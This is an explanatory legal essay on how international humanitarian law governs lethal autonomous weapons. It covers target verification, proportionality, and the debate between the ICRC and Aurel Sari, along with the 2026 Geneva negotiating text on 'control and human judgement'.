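# Human-machine interaction as a legal condition for deploying lethal autonomous weapons, and how to verify it

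## What the weapons are and which law applies to them

A lethal autonomous weapon system (LAWS) is a weapon, with its linked technology, that can identify, select and engage (apply force to) a target without intervention by a human operator. Navies have had guns that work this way since 1980, and some weapons that fit the definition contain no artificial intelligence. Armed forces now want to use these weapons against more kinds of target and in more places. Governments have been discussing since 2014 what people must do before, during and after an attack for such use to be lawful. If a state promises that its people will play a certain part, someone must also be able to check whether they do.

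International humanitarian law (IHL), which governs conduct in armed conflict, applies to lethal autonomous weapons. Human-machine interaction means everything people do to set up, limit, supervise, stop and account for a weapon across its life, and the interfaces they use to do it.

### From activation to strike

*Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), describes how these weapons work. After a person activates the weapon, its sensors measure things such as heat, shape, speed or radio emissions. The weapon compares the readings with a target profile, which is a stored set of features of a kind of object, such as the radar signature of a type of military vehicle. If they match, it strikes. The user has therefore chosen a category of target, an area and a period. Most of the legal difficulty arises because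 the user does not know which particular object will trigger the strike, or exactly when and where it will happen.

The Phalanx is the simple case. It is a radar-guided 20-millimetre gun that serves as a warship's last layer of defence against missiles and aircraft. According to the US Navy's fact file *MK 15* (2021), the Phalanx itself searches for, detects, evaluates, tracks and fires at targets, then assesses whether it has destroyed them. It fires 4,500 rounds a minute from a magazine of 1,550, enough for about twenty seconds of shooting. The gun is designed this way because its targets move so fast. A missile flying at roughly the speed of sound covers five kilometres in fifteen seconds, and a crew that stopped to deliberate over each one could lose the ship.

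Although Phalanx is highly automated, it is comparatively easy to control. The Dutch peace organisation PAX points out in *Increasing Complexity* (2023) that users of older defensive systems are on site, can see circumstances change and can switch the weapon off. The target profiles are also simple enough (projectiles in the sky) for an operator to understand what might trigger the weapon. Many current uses of autonomous weapons share these features. The ICRC reports that armed forces mostly use them against missiles, radars and warships, generally where no civilians are present, and almost always with a human operator who watches in real time and can intervene.

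The Harpy is an Israeli loitering munition, a flying bomb that circles until it finds something to hit. According to *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, by the international lawyer Aurel Sari (2026), a crew launches it into a predefined area, where it searches for radar emissions, compares them with a library of known hostile signatures and attacks any match without further human confirmation. Its target profile is narrow, but the people who launched it are somewhere else when it strikes.

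Even the Harpy does only a small part of what soldiers mean by selecting a target. Under the NATO doctrine Sari examines, commanders issue guidance, analysts find and describe candidates, reviewers assess whether each candidate is a lawful objective, planners rank those that pass, and the attacking crew confirms that it has found the target on the list. An autonomous weapon takes over the last part of this sequence. Sari thinks a deployed weapon that could carry out the whole sequence is unrealistic for now, because it would need something like the computing power and intelligence of a headquarters. The most often cited counterexample is the reported use of Turkish-made Kargu-2 loitering munitions in Libya in 2020. A UN panel said they had a "fire, forget and find" capability, but its account does not establish that they carried out any of the earlier steps.

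Some related technologies fall outside the definition. The crew of a remotely piloted drone watches a video feed, picks the target and releases the weapon, so the drone is not autonomous even though the crew is far away. Software that helps the crew look does not make it autonomous either. UNODA's *Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, an explainer from the UN's disarmament office, gives the example of a vision program that draws an operator's attention to notable objects but cannot respond to them. A weapon also does not meet the ICRC's definition merely because it navigates autonomously or homes in on a target that a person has already chosen. However, a remotely piloted drone becomes a LAWS if an engineer adds a mode in which it can find and attack a target of its own after the radio link fails. The working characterisation that states agreed in September 2026 depends on what a system can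 do, regardless of what its designers intended it for.

Decision-support systems are harder to distinguish from LAWS in practice than in theory. These programs recommend targets or actions to people but do not themselves apply force. Project Maven, a US programme, detects and classifies objects in video and satellite imagery; Israel's Habsora reportedly cross-references telephone, image and location data to suggest targets. At least one human decision comes between their output and any strike, but Sari notes that automation may leave the operator with little to do except confirm. An officer who quickly confirms a long list of machine-generated targets may exercise less judgement than a sailor keeping an attentive watch over a Phalanx, even though only the Phalanx counts as an autonomous weapon.

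The United Kingdom disputed even that example in 2018, arguing that Phalanx can detect a target from parameters its controller sets, but cannot both detect and select one by its own reasoning. Mines are also disputed. The ICRC classes them as unsophisticated autonomous weapons, while many participants in the Geneva talks exclude them because mines already have their own treaty.

### Approving, supervising and setting limits

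People can take part in an attack at three points. They can approve each strike before it happens (a human "in the loop"). They can watch the weapon operate, with the power to stop it ("on the loop"). Or they can set limits beforehand on the target types, area, duration, number of engagements and conditions of use, after which the weapon runs without them ("out of the loop").

The labels describe a mode of operation, and one weapon can have several. An older US Navy page on Phalanx describes the gun as automatic against missiles and aircraft, but as a "man-in-the-loop" system against small fast boats and small aircraft flown by terrorists. The difference makes sense because a speedboat may well be civilian, while something that flies at a warship like an anti-ship missile is unlikely to be.

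The labels do not show how much the person knows or has time to do. One operator might have to approve every strike, but have only four seconds for each and see only a coloured box on a screen. Another might approve none, but confine the weapon to ten minutes over a stretch of empty sea, with a target profile that only an incoming missile would match. Only the first operator is "in the loop", but the second knows far better what will be destroyed. Supervision varies just as widely, because the power to stop a weapon is of little use if the strike comes before the supervisor has understood the display.

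There is another reason not to base a legal rule on the labels. A weapon that cannot fire until a person approves the particular target is not acting autonomously in that mode, so a rule requiring approval of every strike would in effect ban the autonomous use of LAWS. That is a coherent policy, but a state that wants to allow some autonomous use under conditions has to specify what the people involved must know, what limits they must set and how quickly they must be able to intervene.

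### The rules on attacks, and whom they bind

The main treaty text is Additional Protocol I of 1977, which supplements the Geneva Conventions. Article 49 defines an attack as violence against an opponent, whether in offence or defence, so a defensive gun is not exempt. Three sets of rules apply to attacks.

- **Distinction** (Articles 48, 51 and 52). Parties may direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. Civilians lose their protection only while they take a direct part in hostilities. An object is a military objective if its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action and its destruction offers a definite military advantage at the time. A warship qualifies by nature. A school does not, unless someone turns it into a command post, and a stored target profile is poorly suited to telling whether someone has.
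- **Proportionality** (Articles 51 and 57). An attack on a lawful target is still unlawful if the attacker should expect it to cause civilian death, injury or damage that is excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. The rule compares two unlike things and gives no exchange rate between them.
- **Precautions** (Article 57). Those who plan or decide upon an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a lawful one, choose means and methods that keep civilian harm to a minimum, and refrain from attacks that would break the proportionality rule. The attacker must also cancel or suspend an attack once it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive.

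These rules govern particular attacks, while a separate rule bans any weapon that its users cannot direct at a specific military objective, or whose effects they cannot limit as the law requires, however careful they are. The ICRC argues that weapons that use machine learning to change how they function after activation would probably fall under that ban, because no commander could foresee what they would do. Article 36 also requires states to review new weapons before using them.

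Additional Protocol I governs wars between states and binds only the states that have joined it. Most have, but the United States, Israel, India and Türkiye are among those that have not. They are bound by customary law, which consists of rules that arise when states follow a general practice because they believe the law requires it. In its study of customary law, the ICRC includes distinction, proportionality and precautions, including the duty to verify targets (Rule 16), among these rules and considers that they apply in civil wars too.

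Customary law covers the core rules well, but its coverage of the details is less certain. As the Geneva group was about to adopt its text on 4 September 2026, Türkiye's delegate stated a reservation, according to the United Nations transcript. Türkiye reads "must" throughout the text as restating each state's existing obligations, and does not concede that such wording reflects settled custom. A duty of human involvement derived from an article of the Protocol binds a state in that position only if the same duty exists in customary law or the state newly agrees to it.

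### Where states negotiate

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with separate protocols on particular weapons. These include mines, incendiary weapons and, since 1995, blinding lasers, which states banned before any army had used them widely. The treaty's parties began informal meetings on autonomous weapons in 2014 and turned them into a formal Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) in 2017 (Congressional Research Service, 2025). Signatory and observer states, the ICRC and campaign groups also take part. The GGE adopts its reports by consensus, which gives every party close to a veto and helps explain why the talks are slow and the wording is deliberately vague. From 2024 to 2026, under the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, the group spent thirty days of formal meetings on "elements of an instrument", deliberately leaving the instrument's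 legal nature open. Its report went to the treaty's Seventh Review Conference in November 2026. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reported that opposition from the United States and Russia kept the conference from agreeing to negotiate a treaty.

### Separate questions, and a word with three meanings

Delegates who agree on whether the law already requires human involvement can still disagree on whether states should adopt a new rule that requires it, or requires more of it. In the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, the transcript of a preparatory meeting in September 2026, Russia calls human control an important element in ensuring compliance with IHL, but sees no convincing case for new restrictions and wants each state to choose its own forms of control. Austria wanted a protocol at the same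 meeting. The ICRC holds that existing law already requires human judgement suited to the context, but that states still need new binding rules to specify the limits.

None of these positions settles whether anyone could verify compliance. A duty can be legally binding and still be very hard for outsiders to observe, as with proportionality, which has bound states for decades without a standing inspectorate. Verification is harder if every state picks its own form of control, as Russia prefers, because there is then no common standard to check against. It is also constrained by access to evidence, and Türkiye also put on record that the September report should not be read as requiring states to share source code or training data.

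The word "verify" adds to the confusion, because lawyers, engineers and arms-control negotiators use it for different jobs. Target verification is the attacker's duty under Article 57 to do everything feasible to confirm that what will be struck is a lawful target. Software verification is an engineer's check that a program meets its specification. Compliance verification means checking that a state, a unit or a weapon meets the rules, and it is what an arms-control inspector does. ("Validation" is no safer. In NATO targeting it includes the legal review of a proposed target; to an engineer it usually means asking whether the finished system suits its purpose.)

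On a ship with a Phalanx, target verification means checking whether an approaching object is a missile or an airliner in trouble. Software verification might establish that the gun fires only at objects above a set speed, but that would not help if someone had set the speed too low. Compliance verification might establish that the navy keeps a trained supervisor at the console whenever the gun is in automatic mode. An inspector could confirm this from accurate duty logs without learning what the gun had fired at.

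## Which legal judgements must be made by people

No article of Additional Protocol I mentions autonomous weapons or explicitly requires a person to approve a strike. Any argument that existing law already requires human involvement must therefore rest on rules that governments wrote with human attackers in mind. The most promising is the duty to verify targets, which Article 57(2)(a)(i) places on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". If verification includes judgements that only a person may make, the law already severely restricts autonomous weapons. Otherwise, the duty restricts them only until machines can verify targets well enough.

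### The duty of target verification

Sari breaks the duty into four tasks:

1. Gathering information about the possible target and the situation around it.
2. Assessing how reliable that information is.
3. Characterising the target in law, which means deciding whether it is a military objective and whether some other rule protects it.
4. Confirming that the object about to be struck is the one to which the first three tasks relate. Sari calls this individuation.

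The fourth task is the difficult one for autonomous weapons. An army's lawyers can decide weeks ahead that mobile rocket launchers are military objectives, but that decision does not show whether the long vehicle a sensor has just detected is a launcher or a lorry. Sari argues that the duty is about identifying the specific target. The treaty's wording supports this reading because it refers to "the objectives to be attacked", not to classes of objective. Practice supports it too. Norway's military manual requires planners to locate "the right person". When a UN tribunal tried the Yugoslav general Pavle Strugar over the shelling of the Old Town of Dubrovnik, it did not accept as a defence that enemy forces might have been somewhere inside the walls. The judges looked for credible intelligence about the specific target and found none.

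This is a duty of effort, so an attacker can fulfil it and still hit the wrong thing. The governments that drafted the Protocol rejected an absolute duty as unrealistic. They instead required attackers to do what is feasible, meaning what is practicable in the circumstances, taking into account both humanitarian and military considerations. The effort has to continue up to the strike. The Danish and Norwegian manuals require an attacker to keep reassessing an object even after putting it on an approved target list. The British manual gives the example of an enemy headquarters that stops being a military objective once the formation has moved elsewhere.

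States disagree about how sure an attacker must be that a target is lawful. According to Sari, the United Kingdom gives a target the benefit of the doubt only if the doubt is "substantial", Norway asks whether the target is more likely than not to be lawful, France and Spain require reasonable certainty, and the United States requires an honest belief that rests on more than speculation. Sari thinks it is a mistake to look for one fixed threshold, because the right level depends on what the attacker stands to gain and how much harm a misidentification would do. An officer can apply a standard that varies in this way, but a weapon that compares sensor readings with a stored profile needs a numerical threshold. Whoever sets that threshold at 90 per cent instead of 70 has made a legal judgement that covers every strike the weapon will carry out.

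### How the work divides in two weapons

The machine does a fairly small share of this work in the Harpy, a loitering munition that attacks radars. Its crew can launch it without knowing where any radar is, and it can search for about two and a half hours. If the radar it is diving towards stops emitting, it aborts the attack. Before launch, people decide that hostile air-defence radars are military objectives, assemble the library of radar signatures and set how close a match must be. Sari gives two reasons for the machine's small share. The Harpy recognises its target by the same feature that defines the category, a hostile radar emission, and it strikes as soon as it has a match, so it does not have to track one object among others.

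The SPICE-250 is a guided bomb made by the Israeli company Rafael. It carries a camera and software that learns before the mission what a type of target looks like. In standard use, a person picks the type and assigns each bomb a particular target, so the bomb does not select anything. Customers set their own policy on whether a bomb that cannot find its assigned target may attack something else, and Rafael has said that it might later let the bomb choose a second target automatically. Sari therefore uses the SPICE-250 as the model for a more demanding, hypothetical case, in which such a weapon searches an area for both air-defence vehicles and self-propelled guns in unknown positions.

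| Task | People, before activation | Harpy, after activation | SPICE-250 type in Sari's hypothetical, after activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | Collect the intelligence behind the target profiles and the choice of area | Senses radar emissions | Searches by camera and detects candidate objects |
| Assessing reliability | Set the confidence that a match must reach | Compares each emission with stored signatures | Classifies each object by learned visual features |
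| Legal characterisation | Decide which categories are military objectives | None | None, unless the software changes its own profiles or thresholds |
| Confirming the specific target | Cannot do it, because nobody has found a specific target yet | Fixes on one emitter and dives | Ranks the candidates, tracks one and confirms the match before impact |

The last column differs from the Harpy's in a legally important way, because a camera registers shapes, and shape is only a proxy for what makes an object a military objective. A matching shape is strong evidence of a military objective for a self-propelled gun but weak evidence for a pickup truck. Between detection and impact, the weapon must also not lose its target and lock onto a similar vehicle nearby.

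### The ICRC's case for judging every strike at activation

The ICRC notes that states and armed groups are abstractions that can apply the law only through people. Those who plan, decide upon or execute an attack must therefore determine whether it is lawful, and they remain accountable for that determination. Machines may carry out technical tasks, but people cannot delegate the determination to "machine processes".

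By definition, the weapon needs no human intervention between activation and strike, so the ICRC concludes that people must make their legal assessments before activation. It therefore treats each engagement as an attack that begins at activation, even if the strike comes hours later. It cites as a precedent the CCW's protocol on mines, which applies several of the rules on attacks from the moment someone lays the mine. At activation, the user must be satisfied that every possible strike will be lawful, whatever triggers it. This covers the whole area and the whole time the weapon is active, allowing for reasonably foreseeable changes.

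The ICRC thinks this demand is impossible to meet for most uses. A user can meet it only by reducing the number of things that could happen. To do this, the ICRC wants operating limits that would confine the weapons to places without civilians, restrict the area, duration and number of strikes, and allow only targets that are military objectives by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars. A profile built on the signature of a type of enemy submarine is unlikely to match a merchant ship, but a profile for utility trucks that enemy soldiers have commandeered will also match trucks in which civilians are fleeing. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives the case of a civilian bus that is a lawful target while it carries troops but not once it returns to its route, even though its shape hasn't changed.

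Judging whether a person may be attacked is harder still. A soldier who lays down a rifle and raises both hands may look to a sensor much like one about to shoulder a weapon. Only the surrendering soldier is protected from attack, and that status can change within seconds. The ICRC finds it difficult to envisage a realistic combat situation in which autonomous weapons could target people without a significant risk of violations, and wants a treaty to ban such use.

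### Sari's objections, and what operating limits can answer

Sari sets out three objections most plainly in *Target Selection by Machines* (2026), an article for the Lieber Institute, the law-of-war centre at West Point. One is that the ICRC cannot separate technical tasks from legal ones, because the law has no separate category for purely technical work. When a weapon collects sensor data and matches them against a profile to a set level of confidence, it is gathering information and assessing its reliability, which Article 57 requires.

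This is true, but it is compatible with the ICRC's position, which requires only a distinction between setting a standard and applying it. A speed camera measures cars against a limit that officials chose, and it does not make law by doing so. The analogy also shows where problems would start, because the camera cannot detect that a speeding driver is taking a child to hospital. A machine can apply a human standard without making a legal judgement only when the features it measures are enough to settle the legal question.

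The objection from individuation is more serious. The duty applies to a specific object, but none has been selected when the weapon is activated, so the person activating it cannot complete the duty. Sari argues that if a person had to make every legal determination before activation, no weapon that selects its own targets could be lawful. Neither the ICRC nor the states negotiating in Geneva accept that conclusion.

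A person can make a judgement about a whole set of objects without having met any of them. The user judges that anything matching a given profile, in a given area and during a given hour, will be a lawful target. If there are good grounds for that belief, it covers each object the weapon finds, and the weapon only has to recognise a match. The judgement therefore depends on those grounds, which operating limits can change more than better software can. Suppose a weapon recognises 95 per cent of rocket launchers and mistakes 2 per cent of lorries for launchers. In a valley with 5 launchers and 500 lorries, it would match about 5 launchers and 10 lorries, so roughly two matches in three would be wrong. In a closed military zone with the same 5 launchers and only 10 lorries, about one match in twenty-five would be wrong. The numbers are invented, but the effect is general. A person chooses where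 to use the weapon, and that choice can make the same weapon with the same threshold either defensible or close to random fire.

Sari's remaining objection is that the ICRC contradicts itself. It rejects classifying objects as military objectives in advance, because an attacker must keep validating the target, and it wants people to go on gathering information during an attack where they can. Yet if the attack begins at activation, only the machine can gather information afterwards. Sari's article does not mention that the ICRC makes an exception to its position on advance classification, "to some extent", for military objectives by nature, which weakens the objection in one respect. The ICRC also wants a person to supervise the weapon and be able to deactivate it, and that person can gather information too. The objection holds where nobody is watching, as with a Harpy an hour after launch,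 because new information then reaches only the weapon and nobody can use it to reconsider the judgement made at launch.

Sari is right that the duty continues after activation, but the machine has to make legal judgements only if its user could not have judged every possible strike beforehand. The ICRC and Sari would agree about hostile radars in an empty desert, but disagree about, say, lorries that might be carrying soldiers through a populated valley. The ICRC would forbid the use because no one could honestly have judged every possible strike lawful. Sari would allow it if a machine could tell the lorries apart well enough, if people could not feasibly do better, and if the military benefit of relying on the machine outweighed the likely harm to civilians.

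### How long an advance judgement lasts

Any legal judgement made when a weapon is activated becomes less reliable as time passes. As Sari notes, Vincent Boulanin, Laura Bruun and Netta Goussac of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) left open in a 2021 report how far in advance an attacker may make the assessment, how long it stays valid after activation, and whether anyone has to keep it up to date. Lawyers also disagree about when an attack by an autonomous weapon starts. Some say it starts at activation, others when the weapon identifies or selects a target, and others when it releases force.

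No treaty sets a number of hours for which a commander's check remains valid, and a single figure would make little sense. The limit depends on how quickly the facts could change enough to make a strike unlawful. At sea, this can sometimes be calculated. If a commander has checked that there are no civilian ships within 50 kilometres of the weapon's area, a merchant vessel doing 15 knots could still reach the edge in a little under two hours, so without fresh information the check is reliable for no longer than that. The Harpy's search time is already longer. In a town, the check could be out of date within a minute, because a bus can turn into the street in that time.

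### Proportionality depends on what is next to the target

The proportionality rule is harder to satisfy in advance than the duty of target verification, because a target profile describes the target but not its surroundings. Suppose a weapon finds two radars of the same type, one on a bare ridge and one beside a block of flats. Striking the first is probably lawful and striking the second may well not be, but the weapon's receiver can't tell them apart because their emissions are identical and both match its library. The military advantage also varies, since destroying a radar that covers tonight's flight route is worth more than destroying an identical one in a sector the fighting has moved past.

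Sari concludes that the rule applies only when there is an actual target, which for these weapons means after activation. The same is true of the duty to choose means and methods that limit civilian harm, and of Article 57(3), which requires an attacker who can choose between objectives of similar military value to pick the one that endangers civilians least. A weapon that ranks the targets it finds is making this kind of choice.

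The ICRC again answers that the user must be satisfied about every possible strike beforehand. The wording of the rule gives this some support, because it concerns harm that an attack "may be expected" to cause and so always involves a forecast. A user who cannot assess each strike can still assess the worst case, by comparing the greatest civilian harm that any possible strike could do with the smallest advantage that any could bring. If the harm is acceptable in that case, it is acceptable in every strike. Where there are no civilians or civilian objects, the expected harm is close to zero and the comparison is easy. In a city, the worst case will nearly always be unacceptable, particularly because the ICRC counts foreseeable indirect harm, such as the effects of damage to infrastructure that civilians depend on.

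This method rules out some lawful attacks. The radar on the ridge, for example, would survive because the weapon might instead have found the one beside the flats. An armed force may think this too cautious and try to avoid it by pooling the strikes, that is, by assessing their proportionality together. Several states, including the United Kingdom, France and the United States, hold that the advantage to be weighed is that of the attack "as a whole". If an entire deployment counted as one attack, a few valuable strikes could be used to justify a disproportionate one. The ICRC accepts pooling only within a finite operation whose strikes belong together, for example when loitering munitions destroy several radars to break open one air-defence system. Even then, the attacker must assess each strike's proportionality, though it may count what that strike contributes to the whole. It must justify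 unrelated strikes separately.

### Three ways to meet the duties after activation

Some duties arise only after a weapon is activated, but they are still binding, and Sari sees three ways an attacker could comply with them.

The weapon could return the decision to a person once it has found a target. That person would then make the contextual judgement, as most lawyers want, but the weapon must send back enough sensor data for them to judge the surroundings as well as the target. The Lieber Institute article calls the resulting delay operationally self-defeating, which is fair when the targets are incoming missiles but much less obvious for a munition that can circle for two hours.

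The attacker could delegate the proportionality judgement to the machine. This keeps the speed and needs no radio link, but Sari reports near-universal agreement that present AI systems cannot make such a contextual, value-laden judgement. Part of the problem is that there is no agreed answer to program. The law sets no rate for weighing civilian harm against military advantage, so an engineer would have to invent one, and a commander would then apply it in situations that neither of them had considered.

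Alternatively, the weapon could break off whenever it detects a risk to civilians. This option is the least technically demanding, because a strike with no expected civilian harm raises no proportionality question. But it would make the weapon much less useful militarily, because the weapon would also have to break off for civilian objects, and in most inhabited places there is a house, a car or a power line near the target. It also works only if the sensors can detect civilians and civilian objects, and a weapon that senses only radar emissions cannot detect a family in a parked car.

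Sari puts one general limit on delegation. If people can feasibly do some or all of the verification themselves, and would do it with greater confidence than the machine, the duty to do everything feasible requires them to. But if human involvement would cause so much delay that the military advantage would be lost, Article 57 would in principle allow an attacker to delegate all four parts of target verification to a sufficiently capable machine.

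Taken alone, that would give states an incentive to buy weapons too fast for anyone to supervise and then plead that supervision was not feasible. The ICRC removes much of this incentive by insisting that the use of an autonomous weapon cannot itself justify leaving out a precaution that another available weapon would have permitted. If a slower system would let someone cancel the strike or warn civilians, the attacker may have to use it. That seems the better view, since Article 57 makes the choice of weapon one of the precautions.

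### Whether the law requires human discretion as such

All of these arguments depend on what machines can do and what users can foresee. *The obligation to exercise discretion in warfare* (Lieblich and Benvenisti, 2016) makes an argument that would hold even if the machine worked perfectly. It treats modern warfare as an exercise of executive power by states over individuals. Officials who hold such power at home must exercise discretion, which means considering the case in front of them rather than simply applying a fixed rule. Lieblich and Benvenisti think that the same duty applies in war and that automated systems cannot perform it, so autonomous weapons are unlawful. An earlier version, *An Administrative Law Approach to the Problem of Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Lieblich and Benvenisti, 2014), explains why they think the comparison with administration has become apt. Most wars now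 set a state against a non-state group, with no clear limit in space or time, and this looks more like a government dealing with people under its power than like two armies meeting on a field.

The argument explains why a person might be wronged by a machine's decision even when the decision was correct, which accuracy statistics do not show. It is much weaker as an account of existing law. The duty comes from administrative law and does not appear in the text of the Protocol, and few states have behaved as if it bound them in battle. Soldiers carrying out an order do not reconsider the whole matter either, because someone else is supposed to have done so already. A defender of autonomous weapons can say that the commander exercised discretion when setting the limits. The reply would be that a soldier can still stop on seeing that the order no longer fits the facts, and must refuse an order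 that is manifestly unlawful. Because the argument concerns power over individuals, it applies more strongly to weapons that target people than to a gun that shoots down missiles.

*Programmed to Obey* (2025), an article in the Columbia Human Rights Law Review, reaches a related conclusion through a different argument. The law of war permits force against legitimate targets but does not require it, so soldiers can hold their fire even when they could lawfully shoot. The article considers this capacity central to how law restrains war. A weapon that strikes everything that matches its target profile removes it, no matter how well the weapon follows the rules. This openly normative argument gives states a reason to require human involvement, but does not show that they already do.

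The text of Article 57 does not settle the matter either. In English, "those who plan or decide" plainly refers to people, and some lawyers infer that only people may carry out what follows. Sari replies that the phrase identifies who bears the duty but leaves open which instruments they use to perform it. The Protocol also presumes that a person, or an object normally put to civilian use, is civilian in case of doubt. Doubt seems to require a mind, but Sari argues that a weapon produces the result the presumption requires if it holds fire below a set level of confidence. That works if the confidence score reflects everything a reasonable commander would have doubted, but a score calculated from shape or radio frequency is unlikely to do so.

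### What existing law leaves to states

Russia's position that each state should choose its own forms and methods of control fits the text of the Protocol reasonably well, since no article prescribes any. The United States has not gone as far. In the United Nations transcript of September 2026, its delegate speaks of "the necessity for control and human judgment in upholding compliance" and lists how existing rules apply to these weapons as one of the subjects that need more work. American policy is flexible in practice. Lieblich and Benvenisti point out that the Pentagon's 2012 directive called for designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment" and let senior officials approve exceptions. Austria told the same UN meeting that many national interpretations could undermine the law.

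States may choose the form of human control, but they must have some where the machine is inadequate. Human Rights Watch wanted a treaty to ban fully autonomous weapons because they could not meet legal standards. The international lawyer Michael Schmitt replied that, if so, customary law already makes them unlawful. By the same reasoning, as long as machines cannot judge proportionality, a person must judge it or the weapon must be kept where there are no civilians. This requirement binds even states that reject the ICRC's theory of activation, because it rests only on the ordinary rules and on what the technology can do. Less human involvement would be required as the technology improved.

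There is less dispute about the person who activates the weapon. That person's legal duties do not pass to the machine, and the ICRC considers an attack indiscriminate if they activate the weapon without knowing what else in the area could trigger it. Sari, who would delegate far more, still says that people may assign a verification task to a machine only if the operator can anticipate the machine's performance and account for it afterwards. The ICRC acknowledges that states disagree about which further limits follow from existing law. A clause in the June 2026 negotiating draft that called for "assessment of legal obligations by a human" could mean that a person must make each assessment or merely that a person must answer for it. Article 57 does not clearly require a person to make each assessment, so a government that wants this has to get it written into a new rule.

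## The wording states negotiated in Geneva

In 2019 the GGE agreed eleven guiding principles, which SIPRI reprints in its yearbook. Under one of them, human-machine interaction can take different forms at different stages of a weapon's life, but it should ensure that any use of the weapon complies with international law. States should consider the operational context and the characteristics and capabilities of the whole system when deciding the quality and extent of that interaction. The principle doesn't specify any task that a person has to perform, so a government could accept it without changing anything it does.

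From 2024 the chair, Robert in den Bosch, tried to name those tasks in a "rolling text", a draft that changed as the talks went on. GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) is the version of 18 December 2025. The chair turned the text into a draft report in July 2026, revised it on 3 September and won consensus for a final version on the evening of 4 September. The text changed a lot in those last days, and Austria's delegate told a United Nations meeting the following week that a few delegations had brought in partly fundamental changes at the last minute.

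The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) contains transcripts of that week's arguments. Speech-recognition software produced them, so individual words may be wrong, and the UN does not treat them as official records.

### Which weapons the text covers

Paragraph 25 of the adopted report, quoted in Sari's *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), sets out which weapons the rest of the report applies to. It describes a LAWS as a combination of weapons and technological components "operating together". The combination must be "capable of" identifying, selecting and engaging a target, without intervention by a human being operating the system, "in a way that results in loss of life". All three functions are required, whereas the provisional wording of November 2024, which the Congressional Research Service reproduces, had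 "identify and/or select".

According to the United Nations transcript, the chair explained the words "capable of" at the last formal session before adoption. They apply to everything that follows them in the definition, and the group had considered but not adopted definitions based on a system's purpose or primary function. A navy therefore cannot exclude a gun that has an automatic mode by pointing out that its crew normally approves each shot. This makes the definition hard to evade on paper, but it can be difficult for outsiders to apply, because two drones with identical airframes can have different software, and only one of them may be able to pick its own targets.

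The adopted version refers to loss of life, which the main sentence of the December draft did not mention. A separate clause in that draft kept a weapon within the definition even if its users only damaged objects or caused injury. On the chair's reading, the adopted version has much the same scope, because it covers a system that can kill whenever someone uses it, even against an unmanned radar. According to the United Nations transcript for the afternoon of 3 September, a delegate from Nottingham University had objected that a similar draft ranked weapons that kill above weapons that injure people or destroy objects, a ranking the law of distinction does not make.

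A weapon falls outside the definition if people have already chosen its targets, including a "specific group of targets". The chair recorded that the people who plan, decide upon or carry out the attack must have determined the group themselves, for example by identifying a particular enemy formation. If they specify only a category and the system selects which objects in it to attack, the system is still a LAWS. So a crew that spots six tanks on a road and sends six munitions to divide the tanks among themselves is probably not using a LAWS, but it would be if it sent the same munitions to look for any tank in the valley. This is a sensible legal distinction, since in the first case the crew has confirmed its specific targets. But the tanks may move on, or a civilian lorry may join them, before the munitions arrive, and the safeguards in the rest of the text would not apply.

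Sari worries mainly about networks. Earlier drafts had required "functionally integrated" components, which meant that a component counted only if the weapon needed it to work. A military weather station that sends data to a missile battery would not count, because the battery can fire without it. The chair told delegates that "operating together" has the same meaning but that they were less likely to interpret it in different ways. Sari doubts this. In a modern network, one sensor may detect a candidate target, another may confirm it and any of several launchers may fire, and these roles can change from one strike to the next. The components that make up the "weapon" can therefore change, and it may be impossible to determine them in advance.

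Combined with the capability test, the looser wording could also cover a radar or an analysis program merely because it can contribute to targeting. States might then have to put it through the legal review that Article 36 requires for weapons. Sari does not think this breadth is necessarily a flaw, and it does stop a government from splitting a weapon into parts that each look harmless. Still, paragraph 25 gives reviewers and inspectors little help in determining which machines they must examine.

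### "Control and human judgement"

The December draft called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" to ensure that the use and effects of LAWS comply with international law. The July draft dropped "context-appropriate" and made clear that "human judgement and control" did not mean constant direct human control. In the final week the chair reversed the order to "control and human judgement", and the adopted report kept that order.

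The change means that "human" now describes only the judgement. Israel told the United Nations session on these paragraphs that the old phrase, read as a single concept, could suggest that someone must control the system throughout its operation. In practice, Israel said, people may exercise judgement through design, operating parameters, mission planning and the decision to activate. The United Kingdom added that human mechanisms are only one part of the controls an armed force relies on.

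Pakistan replied that people take every control measure. A person limits the area and duration, sets the target profile and can deactivate the weapon. Pakistan argued that if the text attached "human" to "judgement" but not to "control", a reader might infer that a machine can control itself. Norway, Sri Lanka and China also preferred the old word order, though Norway was willing to give way. Belgium reminded the other delegations that "human judgement and control" was already a concession by states that had wanted "meaningful human control".

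The draft of 3 September still recognised that human beings exercise the control, as the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots acknowledged that day while pressing for stronger text. Pakistan's reading would be a serious problem if the phrase stood alone. Israel is also largely right about the law. The ICRC, which wants far stricter rules than Israel does, told the same session that humanitarian law requires people to control a weapon's effects in the circumstances of a particular attack, but not necessarily to control the weapon itself directly.

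The more important disagreement was about when control has to exist. The chair had suggested that people could exercise control "directly or indirectly, provided they determine" from the anticipated effects that the use would comply with humanitarian law. Norway objected that this made a judgement before activation sufficient in every case, although the duty of constant care can require attackers to reassess when circumstances change. Pakistan thought a state could satisfy the paragraph by making the determination in good faith, regardless of whether it could restrain the weapon afterwards. Israel objected that the paragraph required too much, arguing that the law requires a lawful result but not a human determination for each use.

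Ireland proposed that people should also "retain the capacity to give effect to that judgment" for as long as the system was operating. Singapore answered that incoming threats can reach an air-defence system within seconds, too quickly for anyone to intervene meaningfully. Norway replied that it did not read the proposal as requiring constant direct control. On its reading, people must be able to apply a judgement to the weapon at the moment the law requires one, but they need no link to the weapon when the law requires no new judgement. Finland, which spoke later, still wanted to delete "throughout the operation of the system" because every weapon has a point of no return.

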